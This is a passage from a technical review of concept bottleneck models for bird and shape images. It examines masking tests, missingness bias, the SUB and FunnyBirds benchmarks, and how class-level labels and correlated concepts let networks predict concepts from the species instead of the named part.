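| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Local-patch model | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 |

Blurring the named part lowers the CEM's concept scores by only 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowers them by nearly as much, 0.031. Yet blurring the named part changes the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. This can happen because a CEM's label predictor receives a vector for each concept, and the vectors can change while the scores stay almost the same. A user who looked only at the scores would find little to explain the new label. These label changes don't prove that the prediction depended on the named part in particular, since blurring another part of the bird might also change the prediction.

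It's tempting to conclude that the local model is about thirteen times as sensitive to the named part as the CEM, but the raw drops are not comparable, for several reasons:

- The local model's scores are cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1.
- Probabilities near 1 hide large changes in the network's output. If a CEM score falls from 0.999 to 0.965, the drop is only 0.034, but the value that enters the sigmoid has fallen from 6.9 to 3.3.
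- The local model receives photographs cropped around the bird and the CEM does not, so the same part can fill a different share of the image.
- The two models use different image networks, and Saralajew and colleagues evaluated 69,228 pairs of image and concept for the local model but 25,994 for the CEM.

Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare masks only within each model. Hiding the named part lowers the local model's score much more than a random mask does, partly because the model is designed so that a mask that misses the best-matching patch cannot lower the score. Comparing the named part with unrelated parts is a harder test. Blurring an unrelated part lowers the score by 0.284, almost two-thirds of the drop for the named part. The local model's scores clearly depend on particular places in the image, but often not on the place that the concept names.

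Other researchers have applied removal tests to different models and regions. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deleted the named parts to test label-free CBMs. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) removed the background, which should hurt predictors that rely on it, and found that its own CBM design was less sensitive to the removal than the alternatives. Removing the background can't reveal whether a predictor uses the breast to predict wing color, because the breast is still in the image.

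### Robustness or insensitivity?

When a score barely changes under either mask, the predictor may be robust. Birds are often partly hidden by leaves and branches, so a good predictor's score for a black wing should stay stable when a mask leaves some of the wing visible.

Raman and colleagues tested concepts about the tail by increasing the mask's radius from 1 to 30 percent of the image width. They looked only at predictions with at least 75 percent confidence. If the predictor needed the tail, its confidence should have fallen toward 50 percent. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest, which badly distorted the images, changed them little. A few tail feathers left visible are therefore unlikely to explain why the predictor stayed confident.

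The predictor may also use the named part along with something else. Suppose the score for "black wing" is high whenever the wing looks black or the breast looks yellow. Hiding only the goldfinch's wing or only its breast then leaves the score unchanged, but hiding both would make it drop sharply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the general problem, which is that occlusion measures only what a patch adds when everything else is visible, and the estimate is biased unless the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. A bird's parts are far from independent, because they all depend on its species.

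A small drop therefore shows that the score can stay high without the named part, but it doesn't show that the predictor makes no use of that part. The distinction matters to someone trying to understand the network, but less to a user who wants to know whether a black wing is visible, because either way the score stays high when no wing is in view.

Neural networks can be trained to avoid such confidence. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a CBM trained with a different concept loss became much more uncertain when something blocked the object. When the concept was fully covered, its uncertainty often reached the maximum, while the other models tended to remain confident that the concept was present. With class-level labels, though, training rewards that confidence, since the label is "black wing" whether or not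 the wing is visible.

### Are the edited images too unnatural?

A more serious objection is that networks behave strangely on images unlike those they were trained on. A photograph with a part blacked out is such an image, so the score may change because of the black patch rather than because the part is missing.

Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this effect in ordinary image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out small squares in photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. For a picture of a flatworm, its predictions included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Removing the regions that an explanation method had ranked as most important changed predictions about as often as removing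 random regions did.

Raman and colleagues found the same pattern on CUB, where relevant and irrelevant masks had almost equal effects. The standard CBM's effects of 0.113 and 0.107 could mean that black patches disturb all its scores so much that the effect of losing the right part is hidden by the noise. But for the same type of model, hiding relevant regions had a clearly different effect from hiding irrelevant ones on the synthetic shapes, and a somewhat different effect on COCO. On CUB, disturbance from the patches could explain the effect of irrelevant masks on the standard CBM, but it does not explain why the effect of relevant masks is smaller than the loss of the part should make it.

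The objection is weaker still for the CEM and the probabilistic CBM, whose scores on CUB changed by at most 0.035 on average under either kind of mask. Changes this small leave little noise that could hide a real effect. The CEM's scores were just as stable in the test by Saralajew and colleagues, who used blur.

Masks can also push predictions in a particular direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions switches the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. In a CBM, such a bias could cancel out the drop in score that hiding the part would otherwise cause. A black patch over a goldfinch's wing might look like a black wing, so even a predictor that relies on the wing would keep its high score. Patches in an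 average color avoid this for "black wing" but may cause the same problem for gray or brown parts.

The objection applies even more strongly to locality leakage, because the search looks for the pixels that affect the score most, however unnatural they are. Researchers have long known that small, carefully chosen changes can mislead image networks. On the synthetic shapes, the rest of the image contains no information about a concept, so a leakage of 1.000 cannot come from a proxy cue in the training data. Raman and colleagues repeated the search with a penalty for moving far from the original image, and still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1. The predictor violates locality as they define it, which matters if someone might manipulate images on purpose, but the result is weak evidence about which parts of an ordinary photograph the predictor uses.

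Several remedies exist for ordinary classifiers, but most of them cause trouble when the aim is to test a concept predictor:

- **Training with masks.** Jain and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining networks on images with half the squares missing. If we did this to a concept predictor and kept the label "black wing" when the wing was covered, we would teach it to infer the wing's color from the rest of the bird, which is the behavior the test is supposed to detect.
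- **Correcting the outputs.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction that makes its predictions on masked images match those on the originals. Applied to concept scores, this would treat a justified drop as an error to be removed.
- **Realistic filling.** Prediction Difference Analysis, a method that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* discusses, fills the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the image. For a goldfinch, the likely filling is a black wing, so the missing evidence would return.
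- **Leaving patches out.** Vision transformers process an image as a collection of patches, so one can drop the hidden patches without painting anything over them. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoids the bias. It suits concept tests well, but does not work for convolutional networks, which many CBMs use.

### Matched control masks

A simpler solution is to accept that every mask disturbs the image, and to estimate how much of the change comes from that disturbance. To do this, one hides a different region of the same image in the same way. If x_target is the image with the named part hidden and x_control is the image with the other region hidden, the effect specific to the part is

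[g_j(x) − g_j(x_target)] − [g_j(x) − g_j(x_control)] = g_j(x_control) − g_j(x_target)

Suppose the score for "black wing" falls from 0.96 to 0.40 when we blur the wing, and to 0.90 when we blur an equally large area of the breast. We can then attribute 0.06 of the 0.56 drop to the blurring itself and 0.50 to the loss of the wing. If blurring the breast had also lowered the score to 0.40, we would attribute none of the 0.56 drop to the loss of the wing.

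The control region has to resemble the target. Larger masks usually do more damage, and a random mask may fall on empty sky, where it hides nothing of interest. Yan and colleagues therefore use other labeled parts of the same object as controls, choosing those that don't overlap the target and are closest to it in size. They also shift copies of the target mask to other places where at least 95 percent of the mask still lies on the object. During training, they fill target and control regions with the same mixture of blurred image, average colors and noise, and soften the edges to make the mask's outline less noticeable.

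They use these comparisons to train a CBM so that hiding the named part lowers the score more than hiding a control region does. They then test the model with a different removal method and measure the drops in standard deviations of each score across the test images, which makes scores on different scales easier to compare. Across six datasets, the average drop for the named part ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with this training objective, and from 0.10 to 0.84 when they removed it but kept their other losses for marked regions. The average drop for control regions was at most 0.21 in both cases.

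These results show that a masking test can detect a model's dependence on the named part. They also show that this dependence can remain weak even after training for it, since a drop of 0.20 is no larger than some drops for control regions.

Subtracting a matched control's effect works only if both masks cause about the same general disturbance, and hiding a bird's head may disrupt a network more than hiding an equally large piece of its belly. A mask also removes everything in the region. If the "black wing" score drops sharply when the goldfinch's wing is hidden, and hardly at all under the controls, the predictor depends on something about the wing, but that could be its color, its pale bars or its shape. To test whether it is the color, one has to change the color and leave the rest of the wing as it was.

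## Can a predictor recognize a concept in an unfamiliar combination?

When the goldfinch's wing is hidden, a CBM that guesses "black wing" from the rest of the bird still agrees with the class-level label. Replacing the attribute with a different one reveals the guess. If the wing is now white, a predictor that infers its color from the breast or the species wrongly predicts "black wing" and misses "white wing."

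*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. In its opening example, a blue jay has a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A CBM trained on CUB still predicts "blue crown", and all its other concept predictions also exactly match those for an ordinary blue jay.

If only the crown has changed, two of the CBM's 112 concept labels are different: "blue crown" is now absent and "yellow crown" is present. A CBM that repeats its usual blue-jay predictions therefore still matches 110 of the 112 labels, a concept accuracy of 98 percent. Bader and colleagues score only the attribute they add and the one they remove, so that these mistakes are visible.

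### Two scores

Let D be the set of edited images. For an image x, write k⁺ for the new attribute, k⁻ for the one it replaces, and ĉ_k(x) for the thresholded prediction, which is 1 if the model reports concept k and 0 otherwise. Then

S⁺ = (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} 1[ĉ_{k⁺}(x) = 1]

S⁻ = (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} 1[ĉ_{k⁻}(x) = 0]

S⁺ is how often the model detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is how often it stops reporting the old one. Neither is informative alone, as a few imaginary predictors show:

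| Predictor | S⁺ (%) | S⁻ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the attribute itself | 100 | 100 |
| Recognizes the original species and looks up its concepts | 0 | 0 |
| Reports every concept as absent | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each concept | 50 | 50 |

### Making a blue jay with a yellow crown

Bader and colleagues made their images with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. Such models start from random noise and remove it step by step, predicting at each step how much of the current picture is noise. When the prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tends to draw an ordinary blue jay.

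Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two pictures at once. One prompt describes the blue jay with a yellow crown. The other describes something that the model can draw easily, in this case any bird with a yellow crown. For patterns and shapes, the second prompt names a suitable species, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast. The method then works as follows:

1. Start both pictures from the same random noise.
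2. At each step, predict the noise in each picture separately.
3. Compare the two predictions element by element. Where they are most similar, replace both with their average. Elsewhere, leave them as they are.
4. Reduce the share of averaged elements as the pictures take shape, until the two develop independently.
5. Keep the blue jay and discard the other picture.

If time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture), the share of elements that the method averages is

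η(t) = 1 for t > t_max

η(t) = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))¹⁰ for t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

η(t) = 0 for t < t_min

For colors and shapes, Bader and colleagues set t_max to 0.9 and t_min to 0.2. Noise removal is then identical for the two pictures during the first tenth of the process, but the shared part shrinks quickly. The method averages about 21 percent of the elements at t = 0.8 and only 3 percent at t = 0.7. The early steps fix the rough layout and colors, so a short period of shared noise removal can be enough to give the jay a yellow crown. Patterns are harder, and for them noise removal stays identical until t = 0.6.

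### Filtering

Many of the resulting pictures are still wrong, so Bader and colleagues put most of their work into selection. To find species that FLUX draws reliably, they first generated 20 plain images of each CUB species and kept the 33 for which an existing bird classifier recognized all 20 images. They also chose 45 attributes that a vision-language model, InternVL-2.5, could identify in real CUB photographs with at least 90 percent accuracy.

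This gave 1,485 pairs of species and attribute. For each pair, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images, asked InternVL which attribute the bird had, and kept the 50 images with the most confident correct answers. They dropped pairs with fewer than 50 correctly answered images, which left 831. Volunteers then checked 40 random images per attribute, and the team removed attributes and pairs that too often looked wrong.

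The finished benchmark has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 pairs. It covers 32 new attributes, mostly colors, including "black wing" and "grey forehead". Yellow crowns are not among them, so the blue jay is an illustration rather than a test case.

### Results for CBMs

A separate study showed that the edits are visible to people. Volunteers looked at three images from each pair and chose the attribute they saw from a list. They picked the new attribute 94.0 percent of the time and avoided the old one 96.8 percent of the time.

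The table compares them with CBMs. The last column gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test photographs. For people, this accuracy is how often the worker who described a photograph agreed with the majority label for the species.

| Model | Training labels | S⁺ (%) | S⁻ (%) | CUB concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
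| CEM | Class-level | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Separate network per concept | Class-level | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| Independent CBM | Per-image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM | Per-image | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| People | – | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

The CEM does best of the CBMs on S⁺, but it detects the new attribute in fewer than half of the images. The independent CBM scores 14 percentage points higher than people on ordinary photographs and 53 points lower on S⁺. Its advantage on ordinary photographs is suspicious. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can agree with class-level labels much more often than people do only by predicting the attributes typical of the species.

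Per-image labels made the models less likely to report the old attribute (S⁻ rose by 22 points for the independent CBM and 13 for the joint one), but also less likely to detect the new one (S⁺ fell by about 8 and 7 points).

Bader and colleagues also trained four CBMs on soft labels, which reflect how certain the crowdworkers were. These models had an S⁺ between 5.8 and 12.9 percent and an S⁻ between 91.6 and 94.0 percent, close to the scores of a model that predicts that every concept is absent.

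### The 2026 rerun

Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with the six CBMs in their benchmark, training each three times. The six were the standard CBM, the CEM, an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts in sequence, two versions of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, and a minimal CBM, which adds noise to its concept representations. The last column of the table, 100 minus S⁻, shows how often the model still predicted the attribute that was no longer there.

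| Model | S⁺ (%) | S⁻ (%) | Old attribute still reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.3 | 61.2 | 38.8 |
| CEM | 32.6 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 33.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 30.7 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortized | 33.9 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Minimal CBM | 32.9 | 58.9 | 41.1 |

All six models reported the old attribute more often than the new one. Their scores on S⁺ are too close to rank the models, especially since the minimal CBM's score had a standard deviation of 18 points across training runs.

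The rerun also casts doubt on the CEM's lead in the original study. The original CEM had an S⁺ of 45.7 and an S⁻ of 87.2, while the one Alshami and colleagues trained scored much lower on both. Their CEM was more accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, with 96 percent of concepts right compared with 81 percent for the original. It may have learned the species' concept lists more thoroughly, but the two studies trained their models differently, so other explanations are possible.

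When Alshami and colleagues gave the concept loss more weight during training, S⁺ generally rose and S⁻ fell. They consider this kind of trade-off consistent with models that memorize one list of concepts per class. However, the same trade-off would appear if a heavier concept loss made the models more likely to predict that any given concept is present.

### Vision-language models

Bader and colleagues also tested six CLIP-type models. These models can't easily give a yes-or-no answer about one attribute, so they had to choose among all the options for a part, such as every crown color in CUB, or "none". Random choice would give an S⁺ of 9.3 percent and an S⁻ of 90.7 percent. People scored 92.4 and 97.3 percent on this version of the task.

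The models' S⁺ ranged from 39.2 percent for the smallest CLIP to 46.8 percent for EVA-CLIP. These scores are similar to the CEM's 45.7 percent but are better results, because a random choice would be right much less often for these models than for the CEM. However, the models also chose the old attribute in 18 to 27 percent of cases, two to three times as often as a random choice would.

These models all learned their concepts from large collections of images and captions, not from CUB's class-level labels. Blue jays in ordinary photographs nearly always have blue crowns, so a model can become biased toward the usual attribute even without class-level labels.

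### Is 50 percent the right chance level?

Bader and colleagues conclude that all the CBMs do worse than chance because their S⁺ is below 50 percent, the score of a coin toss. But most attributes are absent from most birds, and a model that has learned only that will rarely predict that a new attribute is present, whatever the species. The CBM with a separate network for each concept is an extreme case. It almost never detected a new attribute and never predicted an old one, yet it got 79.4 percent of concept labels right on ordinary photographs, presumably by predicting "absent" nearly every time.

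Adding the two scores avoids the need to choose a chance level. If a predictor ignores the image and reports each concept with probability q, then

S⁺ + S⁻ = q + (1 − q) = 1

for any q. People score 191 percent on this sum, and the CEM in the original study scores 133 percent, so it did respond to the edits to some extent. The independent and joint CBMs with class-level labels score 92 and 88 percent, and the six models in the rerun between 82 and 92 percent. Totals below 100 mean that the model reports the old attribute more often than the new one. This suggests a pull toward the original species, although part of the deficit could arise if the old attributes are more common across CUB than the new ones, because a model that guesses by frequency would then favor them.

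One can also ask how often a model reports the new attribute for unedited birds that don't have it. The independent CBM got 95.9 percent of labels right on ordinary photographs for the attributes used in SUB. If about 78 percent of those labels are "absent", as the accuracy of the model that nearly always predicts "absent" suggests, its false-alarm rate cannot be much above

4.1 / 0.78 ≈ 5 percent

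Its S⁺ of 40.8 percent is about eight times that. Something in the edited images makes the model predict the new attribute far more often than usual, so calling its performance "worse than chance" is misleading.

This does not show that the model recognizes the attribute itself. A cardinal with black wings looks much like a scarlet tanager, another CUB species. A model that classifies the bird as a tanager and outputs the tanager's concepts will include "black wing", which will be scored as correct.

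### Species or synthetic images?

The CBMs learned from photographs, but SUB contains only generated images. A model that has learned to use the right evidence might still misidentify concepts because these images differ from photographs in texture or lighting.

The benchmark also covers a narrow range of concepts. Only 17 of its 32 attributes are among the 112 that CBMs usually learn, so CBMs are scored only on those 17. The benchmark uses species that FLUX draws well, but the edits don't always preserve them. In the human check, 27 of the 33 species were recognizable more than half the time, and only ten over 90 percent of the time. Bader and colleagues reply that this does not matter as long as the new attribute is visible. That is true for testing whether a model detects the attribute, but it does matter if we want to blame the model's mistakes on the original species, since the model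 may not recognize that species in the picture.

The most direct control would be to run the same CBMs on unedited generated birds. If they predict the usual concepts as accurately as they do for photographs, the generator is not the problem. The selection of species is a weak version of this control, because an ordinary bird classifier recognized every unedited generated image of the 33 species. But Bader and colleagues chose the species for that reason, and the classifier was not a CBM.

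Another way to separate the two explanations is to train and test on images from the same source. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, did this with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds in which each of 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts. They left ten classes out of training but made sure every kind of beak, wing or tail still appeared in the other 40. The test images therefore differ from the training images only in how the parts are combined.

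A joint CBM identified each part correctly 94 to 99 percent of the time on familiar classes. On new combinations of parts, its accuracy fell to 26 percent for tails and 72 to 81 percent for beaks, eyes and wings. Small networks that each saw only a crop of one part were at least 98 percent accurate on the same classes, so the parts were easy enough to recognize.

The CBM's mistakes also tended to produce a combination of parts that belonged to a bird class from training. Ngo and colleagues accepted a classification only if exactly one class matched all the parts that the model reported. For new combinations, 93 percent of the joint CBM's accepted classifications were wrong. When they trained the model again, 99.8 percent of the wrong ones named a class from training. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other 49 classes, only 82 percent would have named a class from training.

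To find the source of the errors, they covered one part and checked whether the model became less likely to report the part that usually accompanies it in training. The likelihood fell by 5.5 percentage points on average, but did not fall for the networks that saw only crops. Some of the CBM's errors therefore come from inferring one part from another, which does not require recognizing the class as a whole. The effect is modest, though, and other cues may account for much of the drop in accuracy.

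FunnyBirds shows that a CBM can fail on new combinations even when the type of image stays the same. This makes the same explanation more plausible for SUB, but it does not show how much of the failure on SUB comes from the generated images. Not every error on a new combination is an inference from the rest of the object, either. When Ngo and colleagues held out combinations of features on real traffic signs, reading each part from its own crop lowered the error rate among accepted classifications from 99.8 percent to 67 percent. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

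## Why do class-level labels and correlated concepts teach the wrong evidence, and do better labels help?

A CBM is trained on labels for which concepts are present in an image, but not where they are. If another cue predicts these labels as well as the named part does, as species does on CUB, training does not favor the part over that cue.

### The lookup solution

All photographs of a species share one list of class-level labels, so a network can get every label right by recognizing the species and outputting its list. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to using the predicted species as the key to a lookup table.

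Such a network loses little accuracy when it mistakes one species for another, because the two lists overlap. If it recognizes the species in a share a of photographs, and a wrongly chosen list agrees with the right one on a share r of concepts, its concept accuracy is

a + (1 − a)r

Suppose the network recognizes 70 percent of species, and the concept lists it outputs for the rest are 80 percent correct. Its concept accuracy is then 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94, even though it has not detected any concepts.

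Results from real CBMs are compatible with this. The independent model of Koh and colleagues got 24.0 percent of species and 3.4 percent of concept labels wrong. A lookup network with the same species accuracy would have the same concept error if the concept lists it gave for misidentified species were 86 percent correct. That is plausible, since even two unrelated lists that each contain a fifth of the concepts would agree on about 68 percent of them. But a network that detected every concept separately and then inferred the species could produce the same error rates.

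Independent training still allows the lookup solution. The concept predictor is trained without species labels, but each species has its own list of 112 concept labels, so the list identifies the species. This may be why Margeloiu and colleagues found misplaced saliency maps in independent models as well as joint ones.

Cues to the species can also come from the background. To make the TravelingBirds dataset, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo, and for the test they shuffled the pairing. The CBMs then got about 7 percent of concept labels wrong, compared with about 3 percent on ordinary CUB. Some of the increase probably comes from concept predictors that used the background, though pasted birds may also be harder to identify.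 The CBMs still did better than an ordinary network, which got the species wrong 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that several species share each concept, so it appears on several backgrounds during training.

Because of the lookup solution, agreement between networks also doesn't show that they detect concepts from the right evidence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained joint CBMs on CUB from five random starting points. Their concept predictors agreed on 95.7 percent of thresholded predictions. Combining the concept predictor of one CBM with the label predictor of another reduced species accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on average. The scores therefore mean much the same thing in every network, but five networks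 that had all learned to look up the species would agree just as well. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that concept labels do not prevent networks from relying on the wrong evidence. If wings always appeared against a blue background, a network could use the background to predict them.

### How well do class-level labels describe the photographs?

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original labels for each image. The two agree on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Among the roughly 55 percent of pairs where the worker was certain, agreement rises only to 84 percent.

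In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. This happens when only a minority of a species' photographs show the concept, for example because males and females look different, so the majority vote removes it. In the rest, the class-level label marks a concept as present that the worker did not report, often because the part is hidden or too small to see. This is especially common for wings and tails. Workers also make mistakes. For example, one photograph shows only a bird's head but has labels for its body and tail.

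A predictor whose outputs exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82 percent on class-level labels. The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained reach about 95 percent. They conclude from this gap that such models must be predicting what is typical of the species.

This conclusion is a little too strong, because it treats the workers' labels as the truth. Suppose the class-level labels are correct for a share t of pairs, and workers make random mistakes on a share e. The two sets of labels then agree on a share

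t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

With t = 0.95 and e = 0.144, this comes to 0.82. So if workers were wrong about one pair in seven, a perfect detector could reach 95 percent on class-level labels without guessing. Non-experts could conceivably be wrong that often, even among answers they felt certain about.

The argument is stronger for hidden parts, because a network can match a hidden part's label only by inferring it from the rest of the image. Raman and colleagues suggest that this is how CBMs learn to predict a bird's tail color from its chest.

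The predictions also stay close to the species lists. Saralajew and colleagues rounded a CEM's 112 concept scores for each test photograph and compared them with the closest species list. On average, 3.9 concepts differed. The workers' description of a photograph differs from the list for its own species on about 20 concepts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a description may be closer to another species' list, but a gap this large suggests that the CEM mostly outputs concepts in the combinations it was trained on.

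### When one concept predicts another

Class-level labels are an extreme case because the species determines every concept label. Even when each image is labeled accurately, a network can take a shortcut if some concepts usually occur together. Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is possible.

Suppose a network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and concept j is not one of them. A clue is a known concept i with a value r that usually goes with a particular value q of concept j. For example, a yellow breast might usually go with black wings. The theorem assumes s clues that each satisfy

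P(c_j = q | c_i = r) ≥ 1 − α

P(c_i = r) ≥ β

so each clue is wrong at most a share α of the time and applies at least a share β of the time. It concludes that some predictor of concept j uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

The proof constructs this predictor. It checks the clues one by one, outputs the value suggested by the first clue that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. With five clues that are each 95 percent reliable and apply half the time, α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, and the bound is

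0.05 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.08

By this bound, a network could predict "black wing" with about 92 percent accuracy without using the wing.

However, the proof relies on two assumptions that the theorem does not state. It multiplies the probabilities that the earlier clues do not apply, which is valid only if the clues are independent. It also assumes that each clue remains just as reliable when the earlier ones do not apply.

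Without independence, the bound can fail. Suppose the five clues always occur together, in half of the photographs, and black wings are equally likely to be present or absent in the other half. Checking more than one clue is then useless, and even the best predictor based on them has an error of

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275

A bound that needs neither assumption adds up the errors that each clue could cause:

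α Σ P(c_i = r) + P(no clue applies)

where the sum runs over the clues. If the five clues in the example are independent, this gives 0.125 + 0.031 ≈ 0.16, twice the original bound.

The parts of a bird are far from independent, so the theorem cannot be used to estimate how accurate a shortcut would be on CUB. Its general point still holds, since strong enough correlations make it possible to predict a concept accurately without its local region. But the theorem only proves that such a predictor exists, and training might produce a different one.

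### Do networks learn the shortcut?

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained concept predictors on images of birds, traffic signs and computer-generated shapes.

On CUB, some pairs of concepts are strongly correlated, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. A predictor that detects its own concept should be equally accurate on photographs where both concepts have the same value and on those where only one is present. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy on the test photographs was lower when only one concept was present. For pairs that rarely occur together, such as "small" and "medium" size, it was higher. Some of the difference may arise because, with class-level labels, the photographs that break a pair's usual pattern all come from particular species, and those species may be harder.

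The traffic signs help to separate the effect of correlated concepts from the effect of wrong labels. All signs of one type look alike, so class-level labels are accurate, but many concepts still occur together. For example, an octagonal shape always comes with the word "stop".

Heidemann and colleagues examined the digits 1 and 2, whose correlation is 0.64. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. This suggests the networks used the 2 to predict the 1. If so, accuracy on signs that contain only one of the digits should fall for the 1, but it fell for the 2 instead. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features were also involved. In some of their networks, neither digit seemed to matter.

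The computer-generated scenes give clearer results because the researchers could set the correlation between shapes. Each scene contains two to four of six shapes, with random sizes, colors and materials. The researchers varied the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), then tested the networks on scenes where the shapes were uncorrelated. The networks always recognized the torus. Accuracy for the icosphere fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9, though it fell at lower correlations when there was less training data.

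The usual test, on scenes with the same correlation as the training scenes, would not have revealed this problem. The network still scored well on that test at a correlation of 0.89 and with half of the training data. Removing the icosphere from the scene, checking the peak of the saliency map, and comparing scenes with one or both shapes all revealed the problem.

When two shapes always occur together, their labels are identical, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The table shows accuracy for a few such pairs on uncorrelated scenes.

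| Shapes that always occur together | Accuracy on the first (%) | Accuracy on the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Torus and cube | 100.0 | 44.0 |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4 | 66.1 |
| Icosphere and cylinder | 73.6 | 70.3 |

In the first two rows, the network learned to detect the torus and used it to predict the other shape as well. A score that tracked only the torus would be right about half the time on the other shape. In the last two rows, the network learned a mixture of both shapes.

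The correlation also lowered accuracy for shapes outside the pair. When the cube always came with a torus, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77 percent, although it was not correlated with anything. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21 points. Heidemann and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to shared features. A network that never learns what a cube looks like also lacks features that would help it recognize a cylinder.

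The limit of 0.9 may not hold for other data. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a 2025 paper on methods for identifying known concepts, found that probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations) held steady only up to correlations of about 0.5.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

When two shapes are correlated, the network can learn to tell them apart only from scenes that contain just one of them. Heidemann and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on these scenes by a constant, using a separate network for each concept.

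| Concept | Correlation with another shape | Accuracy without weighting (%) | Accuracy with weighting (%) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | 0.88 | 93.4 | 97.0 | 12 |
| Cube | 0.89 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 12 |
| Icosphere | 0.94 | 71.9 | 80.6 | 14 |
| Cube | 0.94 | 75.6 | 83.2 | 18 |

Weighting helps in all four cases but does not fully make up for the correlation. One reason may be that few scenes contain only one of the two shapes. If each shape appears in half of the scenes and the correlation is ρ, the share of such scenes is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 6 percent at a correlation of 0.88 and 3 percent at 0.94. At a correlation of 1, there are no such scenes to weight.

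These datasets also had only one correlated pair each, while CUB has many. With class-level labels, a network that infers concepts from the species gets the exceptions right too, so giving them more weight would not make it use the wing as evidence.

### Do more varied combinations help?

If correlations cause the misplaced evidence, training on more varied combinations of concepts should reduce it. Raman and colleagues tested this by training networks on between 25 and 100 percent of the concept combinations in their data. They measured locality intervention, which is lower when scores are more consistent among images with the same label. It fell as the number of combinations grew, and with half of the combinations it was 0.06 on the synthetic shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

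This only weakly supports the explanation. The networks trained on fewer combinations also had fewer training images. A network can also give consistent scores without using the right part, and the CUB models that did poorly in the masking tests had trained on all the combinations.

A better test comes from Furby and colleagues, who in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* trained CBMs on pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "Four of Clubs", and the label is the type of poker hand. Every card labeled as present is visible, so the labels are accurate throughout, and only the combinations differ:

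- In the random version, any three of the 52 cards can appear together.
- In the poker version, the researchers balanced the types of hand, so some cards appear together more often than others.
- In the class-level version, there are only 11 cards, and each of the six types of hand always consists of the same three.

Concept accuracy was above 99.9 percent in all three versions, but the saliency maps differed. In the random and poker versions, most concepts had 70 to 80 percent of the map's positive weight on the correct card, compared with 33 percent if it were spread evenly over the three cards. In the class-level version, most concepts had much less weight on the correct card.

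The class-level version has a few exceptions, which Furby and colleagues explain by which cards appear together. The Two and Four of Hearts only ever appear together, so a network cannot learn which picture belongs to which name. The Four of Clubs appears in two hands that share no other card, and its map does highlight the right card.

This explanation is incomplete, because the Four of Diamonds also appears in two hands with no other card in common, yet it is not among the exceptions. Appearing with different cards therefore makes it possible for the network to learn the right card, but does not guarantee it. With only six hands to distinguish, the network can still recognize the hand and infer its cards from that. Even the Four of Clubs has this problem, since its score could be used to predict whether the Six and Nine of Diamonds were present, although they never appear with it.

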